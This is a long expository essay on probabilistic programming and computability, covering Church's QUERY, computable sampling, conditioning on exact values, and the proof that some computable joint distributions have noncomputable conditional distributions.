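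Languages for probabilistic models already existed, but Goodman and colleagues wanted one in which people could write any such model and combine models freely. In their language, Church, they could define `query` in a few lines of Church itself. The function draws a value, returns it if it passes the test, and otherwise calls itself. Conditioning therefore needs only random choice and recursion.

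If a function uses a coin flip to determine whether it rained on Tuesday, calling it twice may give two different answers. Church also has an operator, `mem`, that makes a function store its answer for each input, so that Tuesday's weather stays the same throughout a run. A variant of `mem` sometimes reuses an earlier answer and sometimes draws a new one. Goodman and colleagues use it to extend a sprinkler model so that days fall into types, each with its own chance of rain, without having to specify how many types there are.

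Because `query` is an ordinary function, it can appear inside another `query`. The inner one can represent a person's reasoning, while the outer one represents somebody trying to infer what that person wants. A program can also generate random programs and condition on their output, which amounts to learning a program from examples. Goodman and colleagues admitted that this flexibility made inference much harder, and that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning.

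### More than a fixed network

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, while a recursive program can create variables as it runs. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, give a deliberately naive model of eye colour. With probability 0.1, a person's eyes are blue or brown at random. Otherwise, the person inherits the eye colour of their mother or father, with equal probability, and the program determines that parent's eye colour by the same rule. To determine Bob's eye colour, the program generates eye colours for ten people on average, including Bob, but it may go back any number of generations, so no finite family tree is sure to be large enough.

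The program still gives definite answers. Suppose Bob has blue eyes and his parents share no ancestors. He copies his mother's eye colour with probability 0.45, and otherwise his colour is independent of hers. The probability that she has blue eyes is therefore 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725.

The advantage of recursion has limits. The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) shows how to translate programs in a language without recursion into finite graphs of variables. Freer and colleagues note that any efficient program that outputs a fixed number of yes-or-no values can be drawn as a circuit. Treating every gate as a variable then gives a Bayesian network of manageable size, though it may be hard to read. In *Higher Order Bayesian Networks, Exactly* (2023), Faggian, Pautasso and Vanoni prove that every program in their language that outputs plain data compiles into a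 Bayesian network, even if it uses recursion.

Sometimes the observation limits the recursion. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) presents Tali, a language for models of nested expressions, such as formulas with brackets inside brackets. A random grammar can generate expressions of any size, but an observed expression is finite, so only finitely many random choices can have produced it. Tali can therefore compute exact probabilities for suitably restricted programs, despite unlimited recursion. The restriction rules out programs that keep generating expressions until one meets some condition, which is how QUERY works.

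### Concepts as programs

Church began as a tool for building models, but some of its designers also proposed it as a model of the mind. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg call this the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, and the formal version begins, "Concepts are stochastic functions", meaning functions that make random choices. People can combine concepts, as a language combines words, to think about situations they have never met, and they can judge how probable something is. A language like Church offers both abilities, where older theories based on symbols explained the first and theories based on statistics explained the second.

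The paper's example is table tennis. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve. In any match, each player has a 10% chance of being lazy and playing at half strength. A team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths, and the stronger team wins. These few definitions cover tournaments with any number of players and teams of any size, and they can be used with new kinds of evidence. If Ann beats Ben, and Ben then beats two other people, Ann is probably strong. Learning that Ben was lazy against Ann weakens that conclusion, without any change to the definitions. The program can also model laziness as a choice, by putting a `query` inside the definition of laziness in which the player works out whether the team needs the effort.

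The hypothesis is about how people represent what they know. It leaves open how the brain carries out the inference, and it is very permissive. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum propose a stronger version, in which concepts are functions in a universal language that can express every computable probabilistic model. But such a language can describe foolish patterns of judgement as easily as sensible ones, so finding a program that matches some human judgements does little to support the general hypothesis. Psychologists have to test particular programs instead, such as the one for table tennis, which they have compared with people's judgements.

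### Where do the models come from?

All these examples start with a model that somebody wrote. For some problems, it is reasonable to expect somebody to write one. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* describes programs that read Captchas, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. The programmer writes a program that draws random letters with distortion and noise, then conditions it on the Captcha image. The output is a distribution over possible texts, so if noise has made a letter look equally like a B and an R, it includes both readings. Captchas are a favourable case because computers generate them and a programmer can imitate the process, whereas nobody has a comparable program for a kitchen or an argument between friends.

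Freer and colleagues ask how a reasoner could obtain such models, and say they have answered this only "in a very narrow sense". Their programs learn probabilities and arrows, but only for the 18 variables they start with, so they could not add a twelfth disease however many records they were given. The Church program with types of days goes a little further because it can add new types as needed, but the programmer has already decided that days have types and that types affect the chance of rain.

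One can always add another level to a model. If the right graph is unknown, a program can sample graphs at random, and if some graphs are more plausible than others, another program can sample patterns for the graphs to follow. Freer and colleagues see this as one possible way to learn models, and suggest that common sense may partly consist of knowing how to build them. But each new level needs its own prior, so the top level is always a program that QUERY did not learn. For a general reasoner, that program would have to allow for kitchens, illnesses and other people's motives before the reasoner had encountered any of them.

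## Which distributions a machine can sample

A reasoner's prior program must be one that a machine can run, which limits the distributions the program can describe. QUERY and its two input programs are probabilistic Turing machines, so their only source of randomness is a tape of fair coin flips. If such a machine halts with probability one, the flips determine a probability distribution over its outputs.

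### What randomness adds

In 1956 de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, asked whether a random element lets a machine do anything that an ordinary machine cannot. In a trivial sense it does, because a machine that prints its coin flips produces a noncomputable sequence with probability one. There are only countably many computable sequences, so their total probability is zero. But nobody can choose which sequence the machine prints. They therefore considered machines that must produce a particular result, and proved that fair coins do not let these machines produce anything an ordinary machine cannot.

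If a probabilistic machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability above one half, an ordinary machine can find the answer by simulating the probabilistic machine on every finite sequence of coin flips. Whenever a simulation stops after reading n flips, the ordinary machine adds 2⁻ⁿ to the total for that simulation's answer. Eventually one answer's total passes one half, and that answer is correct. The procedure may take exponentially longer than running the probabilistic machine.

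The theorem also covers biased coins, as long as the bias is a computable number. A noncomputable bias can let a machine solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.1211..., where the nth decimal digit is 2 if the nth program on some list halts and 1 if it doesn't. A machine can work out any digit as reliably as required by flipping this coin enough times, which solves the halting problem. Nobody knows how to make such a coin. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is noncomputable, so an idealised coin with a randomly chosen bias would have a noncomputable one, but its digits would not encode the answers to any problem already posed.

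### From samples to probabilities

A distribution on finite strings of symbols is computable if a single program, given any string and any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that string's probability. Freer and colleagues show that the computable distributions are exactly those that can be sampled by probabilistic Turing machines that halt with probability one.

Consider a program that outputs "rain" with probability 1/3. It flips a coin twice, and outputs "rain" after two heads and "dry" after one head and one tail. After two tails it starts again. Someone who knows only the program can find the probability of rain by listing the sequences of flips on which it stops:

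| Rounds simulated | Stopped with "rain" | Stopped with "dry" | Probability of rain is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 and 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.6250 | 0.3125 and 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.3281 | 0.6563 | 0.3281 and 0.3438 |
| 5 | 0.3330 | 0.6660 | 0.3330 and 0.3340 |

The total for "rain" is a lower bound, because longer sequences can only add to it. One minus the total for "dry" is an upper bound. The same method works for any sampler. If the sampler stops with probability one, the sum of the totals for all its outputs approaches 1, so the two bounds converge to the true probability.

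Without that condition, the upper bound may never fall to the true probability. For example, a program might flip a fair coin, output "dry" immediately on tails, and on heads run another program p and output "dry" once p halts. The probability of "dry" is 1 if p halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so a general method for calculating such probabilities would solve the halting problem.

QUERY is itself a sampler, and it stops with probability one if the condition has positive probability. The table's method therefore applies to QUERY, so a program can compute the posterior probability of any string to any accuracy.

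### From probabilities to samples

Conversely, suppose a program can compute a number α between 0 and 1, and we want a machine that outputs "rain" with probability α. The machine can treat its coin flips as the binary digits of a random number U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It outputs "rain" if U is less than α and "dry" if U is greater.

In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101.... The machine compares the digits of U with these in order, and the first difference shows which number is smaller. If the first flip is 1, U is larger than 1/3 and the output is "dry". If the first two flips are 00, U is smaller and the output is "rain". If they are 01, the machine repeats the procedure with the next two flips. "Rain" therefore has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3. This takes two flips on average, compared with 8/3 for the earlier program. Ackerman and colleagues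 cite a 1976 analysis by Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao which implies that no method can use fewer flips on average.

For an arbitrary computable α, the machine may have only approximations to work with and not digits. Approximations such as 0.49999 and 0.500001 leave it open whether the first binary digit is 0 or 1. The machine can instead keep two intervals, one that must contain U and one that must contain α, and stop once they no longer overlap. (The stopping rule that Freer and colleagues print has too small a margin on one side, and can output "rain" before the intervals have separated.)

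To sample from more than two strings, the machine goes through them in order. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it outputs the first string with probability 1/2. If it doesn't output the first, it outputs the second with probability 2/3, which is the second string's share of the remaining probability. Otherwise it outputs the third. This also works for an infinite list.

### Why a sampler may have to risk running forever

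Both programs for 1/3 could run forever, the first if every flip is a tail and the second if the flips are 010101... without end. These sequences have probability zero, but any program for 1/3 must run forever on at least one sequence of flips.

Suppose that a program stopped on every sequence of flips. Then there would be a maximum number of flips that it ever reads. If there were no maximum, at least one of the two possible first flips would have unboundedly long runs after it. The same would be true of at least one second flip after that, and so on, and these choices would form an infinite sequence on which the program never stops. But if the program reads at most n flips, the probability of each output is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, which can't equal 1/3. A program that produces an output with probability 1/3 must therefore run forever on some sequence of flips. Ackerman and colleagues,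 who credit the example to Martín Escardó, prove the same for every probability that can't be written as a fraction with a power of two as its denominator.

Programs that must always halt cannot choose between three options with equal probability, but programs that need only halt with probability one can sample every computable distribution.

### Sampling can be much faster

Sampling and computing probabilities are equivalent only if we ignore running time. For example, a program can set each of the 300 yes-or-no variables in a logical formula by a coin flip and output 1 if the formula is true. The probability that it outputs 1 is the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰⁰. Running the program once is easy, but the table's method might need to go through all 2³⁰⁰ sequences of flips to find this probability.

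Freer and colleagues note that, unless P = PP, a machine can efficiently sample some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute. If a program could compute the output probabilities of every fast sampler in polynomial time, it could also check whether they exceed one half, which is the kind of question that defines PP. Since PP contains NP, P = PP would also mean P = NP.

### Random real numbers

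Measurements such as temperature or soil moisture require real numbers, which a program cannot print in full. It can represent a random real number by producing a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it for any n. The program uses the same tape of flips each time, so that every fraction approximates the same number. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first n flips, read as binary digits, give such a fraction. Ackerman and colleagues point out that all the standard distributions, including the bell curve, are computable in this sense.

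Even for a computable distribution, a program may be able to approximate the probability of an interval only from below. Close enough approximations of a number will eventually confirm that it lies strictly inside the interval, but they may never show that it lies exactly on the edge.

Edges cause similar trouble for functions. Suppose a controller should switch the sprinkler on if the soil moisture is below 0.3 and leave it off otherwise. If the moisture is exactly 0.3, the controller may receive the approximation 0.3 again and again. It has to choose after receiving only finitely many of these. If it chooses "on", it is wrong, because the moisture is not below 0.3. If it chooses "off", it would make the same choice for a moisture level very slightly below 0.3, which fits the same approximations but requires the sprinkler to be on.

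Every computable function of a real number is continuous, meaning that sufficiently small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. A program that computes the function to a given accuracy reads only finitely many approximations of its input. Any other input close enough to the first fits the same approximations, so the program gives the same answer for both, and the function's true values at the two inputs must be close together.

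The sprinkler controller is still useful. If the moisture level is continuously distributed, it equals 0.3 with probability zero, so a program can compute the right setting almost surely. But some functions still have jumps no matter which set of inputs with probability zero we exclude, and no program can compute these functions even almost surely.

### Conditioning on an exact value

Suppose that soil moisture X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a mushroom appears the next day with probability X. A sensor then reports that X is exactly 0.3172..., with infinitely many digits. The probability of a mushroom should now be 0.3172..., but the ratio formula for conditional probability gives zero divided by zero, because X has zero probability of taking any exact value.

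QUERY also fails. If its condition program checks the first four decimal digits, one run in 10,000 passes on average, and each further digit multiplies the expected number of runs by ten. If the program checks all the digits, then with probability one it rejects every run and QUERY never stops.

A natural remedy is to accept a small range of values and then shrink it. When X is between 0.3 and 0.4, the mushroom has probability 0.35. Narrowing the range to between 0.31 and 0.32 gives 0.315, and narrowing it to between 0.317 and 0.318 gives 0.3175. In this example, the limit and the rate of convergence are easy to see. In general, though, no program can work out how narrow the range must be for a given accuracy. Freer and colleagues derive this from the theorem that conditional distributions can be noncomputable.

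Real sensors report only finitely many digits. A reading of 0.3172 means something like "between 0.31715 and 0.31725", which has positive probability, so QUERY can handle it. A model that includes the sensor's random errors can often avoid the difficulty altogether. But statisticians routinely treat measurements as exact because the formulas are simpler, and a general theory has to explain what they are calculating. Rounding also gives a trustworthy answer only if the posterior doesn't change much within the rounded range.

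### Kolmogorov's answer

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov dealt with exact values in the 1933 monograph that gave probability theory its modern axioms. Instead of defining the conditional probability for one value of X on its own, he defined it for all values together, as a function f. In the mushroom example, f has to satisfy

P(mushroom and X in A) = ∫ f(x) dx over A

for every set A of values that has a well-defined probability. (If X is not evenly spread, the integral gives more weight to the likelier values.) The function f(x) = x passes this test. For moisture levels below 1/2, for instance, the integral is 1/8. Dividing by the probability of such a level, 1/2, gives 1/4, in agreement with the ratio formula.

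A suitable f always exists, but it is never unique when X is continuous. If we change only the value of f(0.3172), to 0.99, every integral stays the same because a single point contributes nothing. Mathematicians call the two functions versions of the same conditional probability. Versions can differ on any null set, meaning a set of probability zero. The fractions form a null set here, so two versions could differ at every moisture level that can be written as a finite decimal. Kolmogorov's definition therefore determines the averages of f but not its value at the moisture level the sensor reported.

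### One circle, two answers

Choosing a version is one difficulty, and the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox presents another. *The Man Who Tamed Uncertainty* (Datta, 2026) works through the paradox, in which someone picks a point at random on a sphere, with equal areas equally likely. The problem is to find the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles.

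If we learned this by measuring longitude, we can start with points whose longitude is nearly right and then narrow the range. These points form thin slices, like orange segments, which are widest at the equator and shrink to nothing at the poles. Half of a slice's area is within 30 degrees of the equator, so the answer is 1/2. The probability density at latitude φ is cos φ / 2.

If we instead measure the point's distance from the circle, the nearby points form a band of equal width all the way round. The parts of the circle within 30 degrees of the equator make up 120 of its 360 degrees, so the answer is 1/3. Datta describes this case with a band around the equator, where the density is a constant 1/(2π), but any great circle can be made the equator by rotating the sphere.

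Both answers are correct, but for different questions. The event "the point is on this circle" has probability zero and determines a posterior only together with the measured quantity. A programmer who uses QUERY with a small tolerance must choose the quantity explicitly, because the condition program has to check either the longitude or the distance.

### When the answer is unique

Once we have fixed the measured quantity, continuity can determine which version to use. Suppose two versions are both continuous at x, and X has a positive probability of falling in every interval around x. If the versions differed at x, then by continuity they would differ throughout some interval around x. That interval has positive probability, but versions can differ only on a null set, so they must agree at x. Ackerman and colleagues trace this observation back at least to Tue Tjur in 1974.

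For the mushroom, f(x) = x is the only continuous version, so the probability given a reading of 0.3172... is 0.3172.... Continuity is reasonable to require because with it, almost identical measurements lead to almost identical conclusions. It also removes the most obvious obstacle to computing the answer, since no program can compute a function at a point where it jumps.

Suppose a program can generate two random numbers, X and Y, to any accuracy, and the conditional distribution of Y given X has a continuous version. Is there always a program, possibly written just for this pair, that can compute the distribution of Y given X = x to any accuracy from good enough approximations of x?

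## A conditional distribution that encodes the halting problem

A computable pair of random numbers can have a conditional distribution that is not computable, and Ackerman and colleagues constructed such a pair. This section first covers their weaker results, each of which leaves a possible way around the problem that the final construction rules out.

### Answers that jump everywhere

The simplest example mixes two ways of choosing a number X between 0 and 1. A program flips a fair coin. On heads, it picks X from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, taking the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. On tails, it draws X uniformly, which gives an irrational number with probability one. The conditional probability of heads given the exact value of X is therefore 1 if X is a fraction and 0 if it isn't.

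This function is discontinuous at every point, because every interval contains both fractions and irrational numbers. Every other version is also discontinuous everywhere, because all versions must agree at the fractions, each of which has positive probability, and can differ at the irrational numbers only on a null set. Since a program can compute a function only where the function is continuous, no program can compute the probability of heads, even almost surely.

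A program can still do well on average. Suppose it outputs 1 if X is extremely close to one of the first ten fractions on the list, and 0 otherwise. It will be wrong if X is a later fraction, which has probability 1/2,048, or if an irrational X falls too close to one of the ten. Ackerman and colleagues show how to choose the distances so that the average error is below 1/1,024. Using more fractions can make the error arbitrarily small, which would satisfy many users. The example also has no continuous version, so it doesn't settle whether continuous conditional distributions are always computable.

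### A tiny change that forces any answer

A general conditioning program would take a joint distribution as input and would have to work from approximations to that distribution's probabilities. Ackerman and colleagues prove that such approximations, however good, determine nothing about the conditional distribution at a particular point.

The mushroom example shows why. In that example, soil moisture was uniform, and a mushroom had probability 0.3172... given a reading of exactly 0.3172... for the moisture. In a slightly different model, the moisture usually takes one of a million evenly spaced values, none of which equals the reading. With probability one in a million, it equals the reading exactly, and no mushroom grows. The new joint distribution is almost the same as the old one, because each moisture level has moved by at most about a millionth and only a millionth of the probability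 has gone elsewhere. But given the exact reading, the probability of a mushroom is now 0. A similar change could make it 1 or anything in between, and using a trillion instead of a million would bring the two joint distributions even closer together.

The map from joint to conditional distributions is therefore discontinuous at every joint distribution, even if we allow only distributions whose conditional probabilities are continuous. This would still be true if we excluded distributions that give a single value positive probability, because a tall, narrow bump in a smooth density has the same effect.

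### Reading the program's text

In practice, a joint distribution is usually given as the text of a program, and a conditioning program could analyse that text instead of relying on approximations. For instance, if it recognised the formula for a bell curve, it could condition using algebra.

Ackerman and colleagues show that this fails too, even under weak requirements. Their conditioning program receives a program that describes a joint distribution of X and Y, and another that computes an exact value x. It has unlimited time and must never output anything false, but it only needs to output one informative fact, such as "given X = x, the probability that Y is below 1/2 is more than 0.01". For any such conditioning program, any computable joint distribution and any computable x, there is a description of that distribution for which the conditioning program never outputs a fact.

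The proof uses Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which allows a program to work with its own text. The new description, D, lists successive approximations to the original distribution and, between steps, runs the conditioning program on D itself. If the conditioning program ever outputs a fact, the approximations listed so far still fit many distributions, and as the mushroom example showed, some of these make the fact false. D switches to one of those and describes it from then on. The conditioning program would then have output a falsehood, which we assumed it never does. It therefore never outputs a fact about D, so D continues to describe the original distribution.

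This resembles the halting proof, in which the program q does the opposite of whatever H predicts. It has a similar weakness, because D is designed to make one particular conditioning program fail, and another might handle it easily. Perhaps every joint distribution with continuous conditional probabilities has some program that conditions it correctly, even though no single program works for all of them.

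### One machine and two hypotheses

The central construction rules this out using a random number X whose digits depend on a Turing machine M. X is written in binary, with the digits after the point numbered from 0. Every digit is a fair coin flip, except that if M halts at step k, digit k has a 2/3 chance of being 0.

A program can generate X without determining whether M halts. To produce digit k, it runs M for k steps, then flips the biased coin if M halts at exactly step k and a fair coin otherwise. Each digit therefore takes a finite amount of computation.

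The density of X depends on whether M halts. If M never halts, X is uniform and its density is 1 everywhere. If M halts at step k, the first k + 1 digits of X place it in one of 2ᵏ⁺¹ cells, each of width 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The first k digits are fair, so they match any given pattern with probability 1/2ᵏ. The next digit is biased and is 0 with probability 2/3. A cell whose last digit is 0 therefore has probability (2/3)/2ᵏ, and dividing by its width gives a density of 4/3. For a cell whose last digit is 1, the density is 2/3. The two kinds of cell alternate from left to right, forming stripes. A machine that halts at step 2 produces eight stripes, while one that halts at step 1,000 produces 2¹⁰⁰¹, which are too narrow for any instrument to distinguish the distribution from a uniform one.

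As a simplified case, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, X is uniform. Under the second, its digits depend on M in the way just described. If the second hypothesis gives the observed value x a density of d, its posterior probability is d / (1 + d):

| What M does | Digit k of x | Density d | Posterior of the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| never halts | any | 1 | 1/2 |
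| halts at step k | 0 | 4/3 | 4/7 |
| halts at step k | 1 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

If we know only the first 1,000 digits of x, the posterior is easy to calculate. We run M for 1,000 steps. If it halts, the posterior is 4/7 or 2/5, and further digits will not change it. If it is still running, the posterior is exactly 1/2, but with more digits it will move to 4/7 or 2/5 if M ever halts. The posterior given 1,000 digits may therefore differ from the posterior given the exact value of x, and we have no general way to find out whether it does.

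A general conditioning program would have to handle this model for every machine M. At x = 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, an answer accurate to within 0.03 would show whether the posterior is 1/2, and so whether M halts. No program can decide whether M halts for every M, so there is no general conditioning program. This argument is shorter than the one with the recursion theorem, but it doesn't show that a conditioning program can fail to output even one informative fact.

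For any particular M, some program computes the posterior correctly, so the model does not show that a single joint distribution can have a noncomputable conditional distribution. If M never halts, the correct program always outputs 1/2, and if M halts at step 5,000, it looks at digit 5,000 and outputs 4/7 or 2/5. We may not know which program is correct, but a function is computable as long as a correct program exists. To rule out every program, one joint distribution has to involve infinitely many machines, so that no finite program can have all the answers built in.

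### All the machines at once

Ackerman and colleagues therefore make the machine random as well. They number the Turing machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, and choose machine n with probability

P(N = n) = (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ,

which is 80% for machine 0, 16% for machine 1 and 3.2% for machine 2. The digits of X then depend on machine N as they depended on M before. The joint distribution is still easy to sample, because the program picks N and runs that machine while it produces the digits. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) writes the whole construction as a short program in the language Haskell.

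The problem is now to find the distribution of N given an exact value x. Let aₙ be three times the density of x under machine n. It is 3 if machine n never halts, 4 if the machine halts and x lies in one of its dense stripes, and 2 if x lies in one of its sparse stripes. By Bayes' rule,

P(N = n | X = x) = aₙ5⁻ⁿ / τ, where τ = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + ....

Written in base 5, the number τ is simply a₀.a₁a₂a₃..., so its digits record what every Turing machine does. A 3 in position n means that machine n never halts, and a 2 or a 4 means that it does. (In the paper's own formula for these digits, the 2 and the 4 have changed places and the stripes are twice as wide, which contradicts the densities it has just derived. The argument works either way.)

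Approximations to τ are enough to determine its digits. The digits after the first contribute between 1/2 and 1 in total, so τ lies between 2.5 and 3 if the first digit is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if it is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if it is 4. Gaps separate these ranges, so a rough approximation identifies the digit. For example, if τ is between 3.90 and 3.92, the first digit must be 3, so machine 0 never halts. Subtracting 3 and multiplying by 5 gives a number between 4.5 and 4.6, so the next digit is 4 and machine 1 halts. Subtracting 4 and multiplying by 5 gives a number between 2.5 and 3, so the third digit is 2 and machine 2 halts. A better approximation to τ would determine whether more machines halt.

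We can find τ from the posterior probability of machine 0 alone. That probability is a₀/τ, and what machine 0 does is a single fact that we can build into a program. In the example, the probability is 3/τ, or about 0.77, compared with a prior of 0.8. Its later decimal places encode whether each of the other machines halts.

Conversely, given a list of which machines halt, a program could run each halting machine until it stopped, check the relevant digit of x and calculate the posterior to any accuracy. Computing this conditional distribution is therefore exactly as hard as the halting problem.

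To obtain two random real numbers, Ackerman and colleagues replace N with a number Y between 0 and 1. If Y is above 1/2, it stands for machine 0; if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, machine 1; and so on. In their picture of the resulting joint distribution, areas that look evenly grey may turn out to be striped at a higher resolution, and deciding whether an area is really uniform amounts to solving the halting problem.

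### Allowing for exceptions

The argument so far has a gap. A program may fail on a null set and still compute a function almost surely, and the computable real numbers, including 1/3, form a null set. A program could therefore fail at every x we might give it and still count as correct with probability one.

The way round this is to choose x at random. Suppose that some program computes the posterior correctly for a set of values that X falls into with probability greater than 5/6. This set must take up more than 3/4 of the interval from 0 to 1. If it took up only 3/4, at most half the interval could have density 4/3 and the remaining quarter would have density 2/3, so the set's probability would be at most

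1/2 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/6.

We can now flip fair coins to produce x, run the program on it and read the digit of τ for any machine. The answer is right with probability above 3/4, so by the theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues, an ordinary machine could find the same answers without flipping coins. That machine would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So any program for computing this posterior must fail on values with a total probability of at least 1/6. No program can make its average error arbitrarily small, as one could in the example with fractions. Ackerman and colleagues use a different argument, without coins, to prove the slightly stronger result that no program can, on a set of probability above 5/6, produce even a series of lower bounds or a series of upper bounds that converges to the posterior probability of a given machine.

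### Smoother and simpler examples

In this construction, the posterior still jumps where two stripes meet. These edges lie at fractions whose denominators are powers of two, which form a null set, so the posterior is continuous almost surely but not everywhere. One might suspect that the jumps make the posterior noncomputable.

Ackerman and colleagues remove the discontinuities in a second version of the construction. Once the machine halts, the remaining digits of X come from a new random number with a smooth density. This density is 4/3 between 1/8 and 1/2 and 2/3 between 5/8 and 1, with gentle slopes in between, and its ends match so that copies join smoothly. The conditional distribution then has a version that is continuous everywhere, and each conditional probability is infinitely differentiable. The density is still constant on three quarters of the unit interval, so the earlier argument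 works with slightly different numbers, and any program must fail on values with a total probability of at least 1/12. Requiring continuity everywhere therefore determines the conditional distribution uniquely but doesn't make it computable.

*On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) gives an easier construction, suggested by an anonymous referee, that uses waves instead of stripes. If machine m halts at step k, its wave is the function 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz), and if it never halts, its wave is the constant 1. Each machine has two hypotheses, one whose density is the wave and one whose density is 2 minus the wave. Each hypothesis has prior probability 1/2ᵐ⁺², so the densities, weighted by their priors, sum to 1 at every z. The observation is therefore uniform, and the posterior needs no normalising sum.

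At z = 0, the wave has height 2 if the machine halts, regardless of when, and height 1 if it doesn't. The first hypothesis for machine 0 therefore has a posterior probability of 1/2 if it halts and 1/4 if it never does. For machine 1, the values are 1/4 and 1/8. The posterior given the single observation z = 0 thus determines whether each machine halts. The joint distribution is still computable because a late halt produces a very short wavelength, and the peaks and troughs cancel over any interval of moderate width.

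Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, describe examples that don't mention machines directly. They start with a noncomputable number α that a program can approach from below through increasing fractions a₁, a₂, a₃, … For instance, α could be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all n ≥ 1 for which machine n halts. Running the machines for longer gives better lower bounds, but we never learn how close they are to α.

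The construction starts with probability spread evenly over a unit square, with X as the horizontal coordinate and Y as the vertical one. At heights below a₁, all the probability in the left half of the square moves into the right half. At heights between a₁ and a₂, the probability in the leftmost quarter moves into the next quarter, between a₂ and a₃ the probability in the leftmost eighth moves into the next eighth, and so on for the whole series. This empties the left edge at every height below α, so given X = 0, Y is uniform between α and 1. Its density there is 1/(1 − α), which no program can compute. Yet the joint distribution is computable, because moves within a very narrow strip don't affect the probability of any wider rectangle, so a program needs only finitely many of the fractions to calculate that probability.

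In this example, the conditional distribution is noncomputable only at the left edge. Bauwens and colleagues modify it by gathering all the probability below α onto vertical line segments, at values of X that are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. For every other value of X, Y is then uniform between α and 1. This version is easy to picture but less convincing as an objection to conditioning in practice, because the conditional distribution is not continuous in X. The special fractions occur in every interval and have conditional distributions of their own. Bauwens and colleagues point out that the construction with machines does not have this defect.

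### How noncomputable is conditioning?

Some problems are harder than the halting problem. For example, even a machine with an oracle for the halting problem cannot determine which machines with that oracle halt. It is reasonable to ask whether conditioning can be that hard.

Ackerman and colleagues answer this for joint distributions whose conditional distribution has a unique continuous version. They compare conditioning with an operation called Lim, which takes a convergent infinite sequence, with no information about how fast it converges, and returns its limit. Lim is not computable. For example, a sequence can stay at 0 while a machine runs and change to 1 if the machine halts. Its limit shows whether the machine ever halts, but no finite run of 0s can rule out a later change to 1.

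They prove that conditioning and Lim are equally hard in the strict sense of strong Weihrauch equivalence: one use of either, with ordinary computation before and after, is enough to do the other. The wave construction shows that conditioning is at least as hard as Lim. For the other direction, we can narrow a range around the observed value, as with the mushroom. A program can compute the answer for each range, and these answers converge to the right one when a continuous version exists. We don't know how fast they converge, but Lim can find the limit without that information.

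If a program can generate the joint distribution and the conditional distribution is continuous, an oracle for the halting problem is always enough to compute the conditional distribution.

Ackerman and colleagues also construct one fixed joint distribution whose conditional distribution alone is as hard to compute as Lim. Part of the observation is an infinite string of bits that can encode any list of numbers, and one can read from the posterior whether each number is on the list. This is hard to compute because a number that hasn't appeared so far may still appear later. The conditional distribution exists at every point, as the limit of conditioning on ever narrower ranges around it, but it is not continuous.

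Earlier work had come close to these results. Kolmogorov's function f, which defines conditional probability through its integrals, is a Radon–Nikodym derivative, a function that reweights one measure to produce another. In 2011 Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch proved that computing such derivatives is as hard as deciding whether each number belongs to a set, given only a list of the set's members, which is equivalent to Lim. Ackerman and colleagues explain that this did not settle the question for conditioning, because the derivatives in the proof did not come from conditional probabilities, which might have been an easier special case. The earlier work also treated functions as identical if they differ only on a null set, so it dealt with accuracy on average rather than the answer for a particular observation. The construction with machines shows that conditional probabilities are no easier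 under either kind of accuracy.

### What the theorem leaves open

None of this makes typical models noncomputable. The prior program in the central construction can run any Turing machine, and nobody would write such a program to model patients or lawns. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* calls such cases pathologies and reports that they do not arise when conditioning in practical settings.

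The computation fails at Bayes' rule, which requires the density of the observation under each hypothesis. In this construction, a program can sample from every hypothesis but cannot determine whether the density is 1, 4/3 or 2/3. This problem doesn't arise in most statistical models, where the density has a known formula, and random measurement error often removes it too.

The theorem is also about unlimited accuracy. In the central construction, a program with a table of the halting steps of the first five machines, which treated all later machines as if they never halted, could compute the posterior probability of every machine to within 0.001. Greater accuracy would take a longer table, but a finite one is enough for any fixed accuracy. No single program can reach every accuracy, because it would need the whole infinite table. A person or robot deciding whether to take an umbrella needs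 only the first few decimal places.

The theorem matters more to designers of probabilistic programming languages. The most expressive of these languages, such as Church, can describe every distribution that a probabilistic Turing machine can sample. Ackerman and colleagues note that such languages had come to support conditioning for more and more kinds of model. But support for exact observations of continuous quantities was still incomplete, and the theorem shows that it always will be in a language this expressive.

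## When conditioning can be computed

Roy (2011), in *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, concluded from the noncomputability theorem that the designers of a sufficiently powerful language must choose which special cases of conditioning to support. Several positive theorems describe cases they can safely support.

### Observations with separate values

Conditioning is simplest when the observation's possible values are clearly separate and all have positive probability, as with a count or a sensor reading with four decimal places. QUERY can condition on any of these values, and Ackerman and colleagues prove that a single program can handle them all.

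The unknown quantity can still be continuous. In the mushroom example, where the probability of a mushroom equals the soil moisture, someone who sees a mushroom can ask how wet the soil was. QUERY keeps the runs that produce a mushroom, and the probability that the moisture was above 1/2 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

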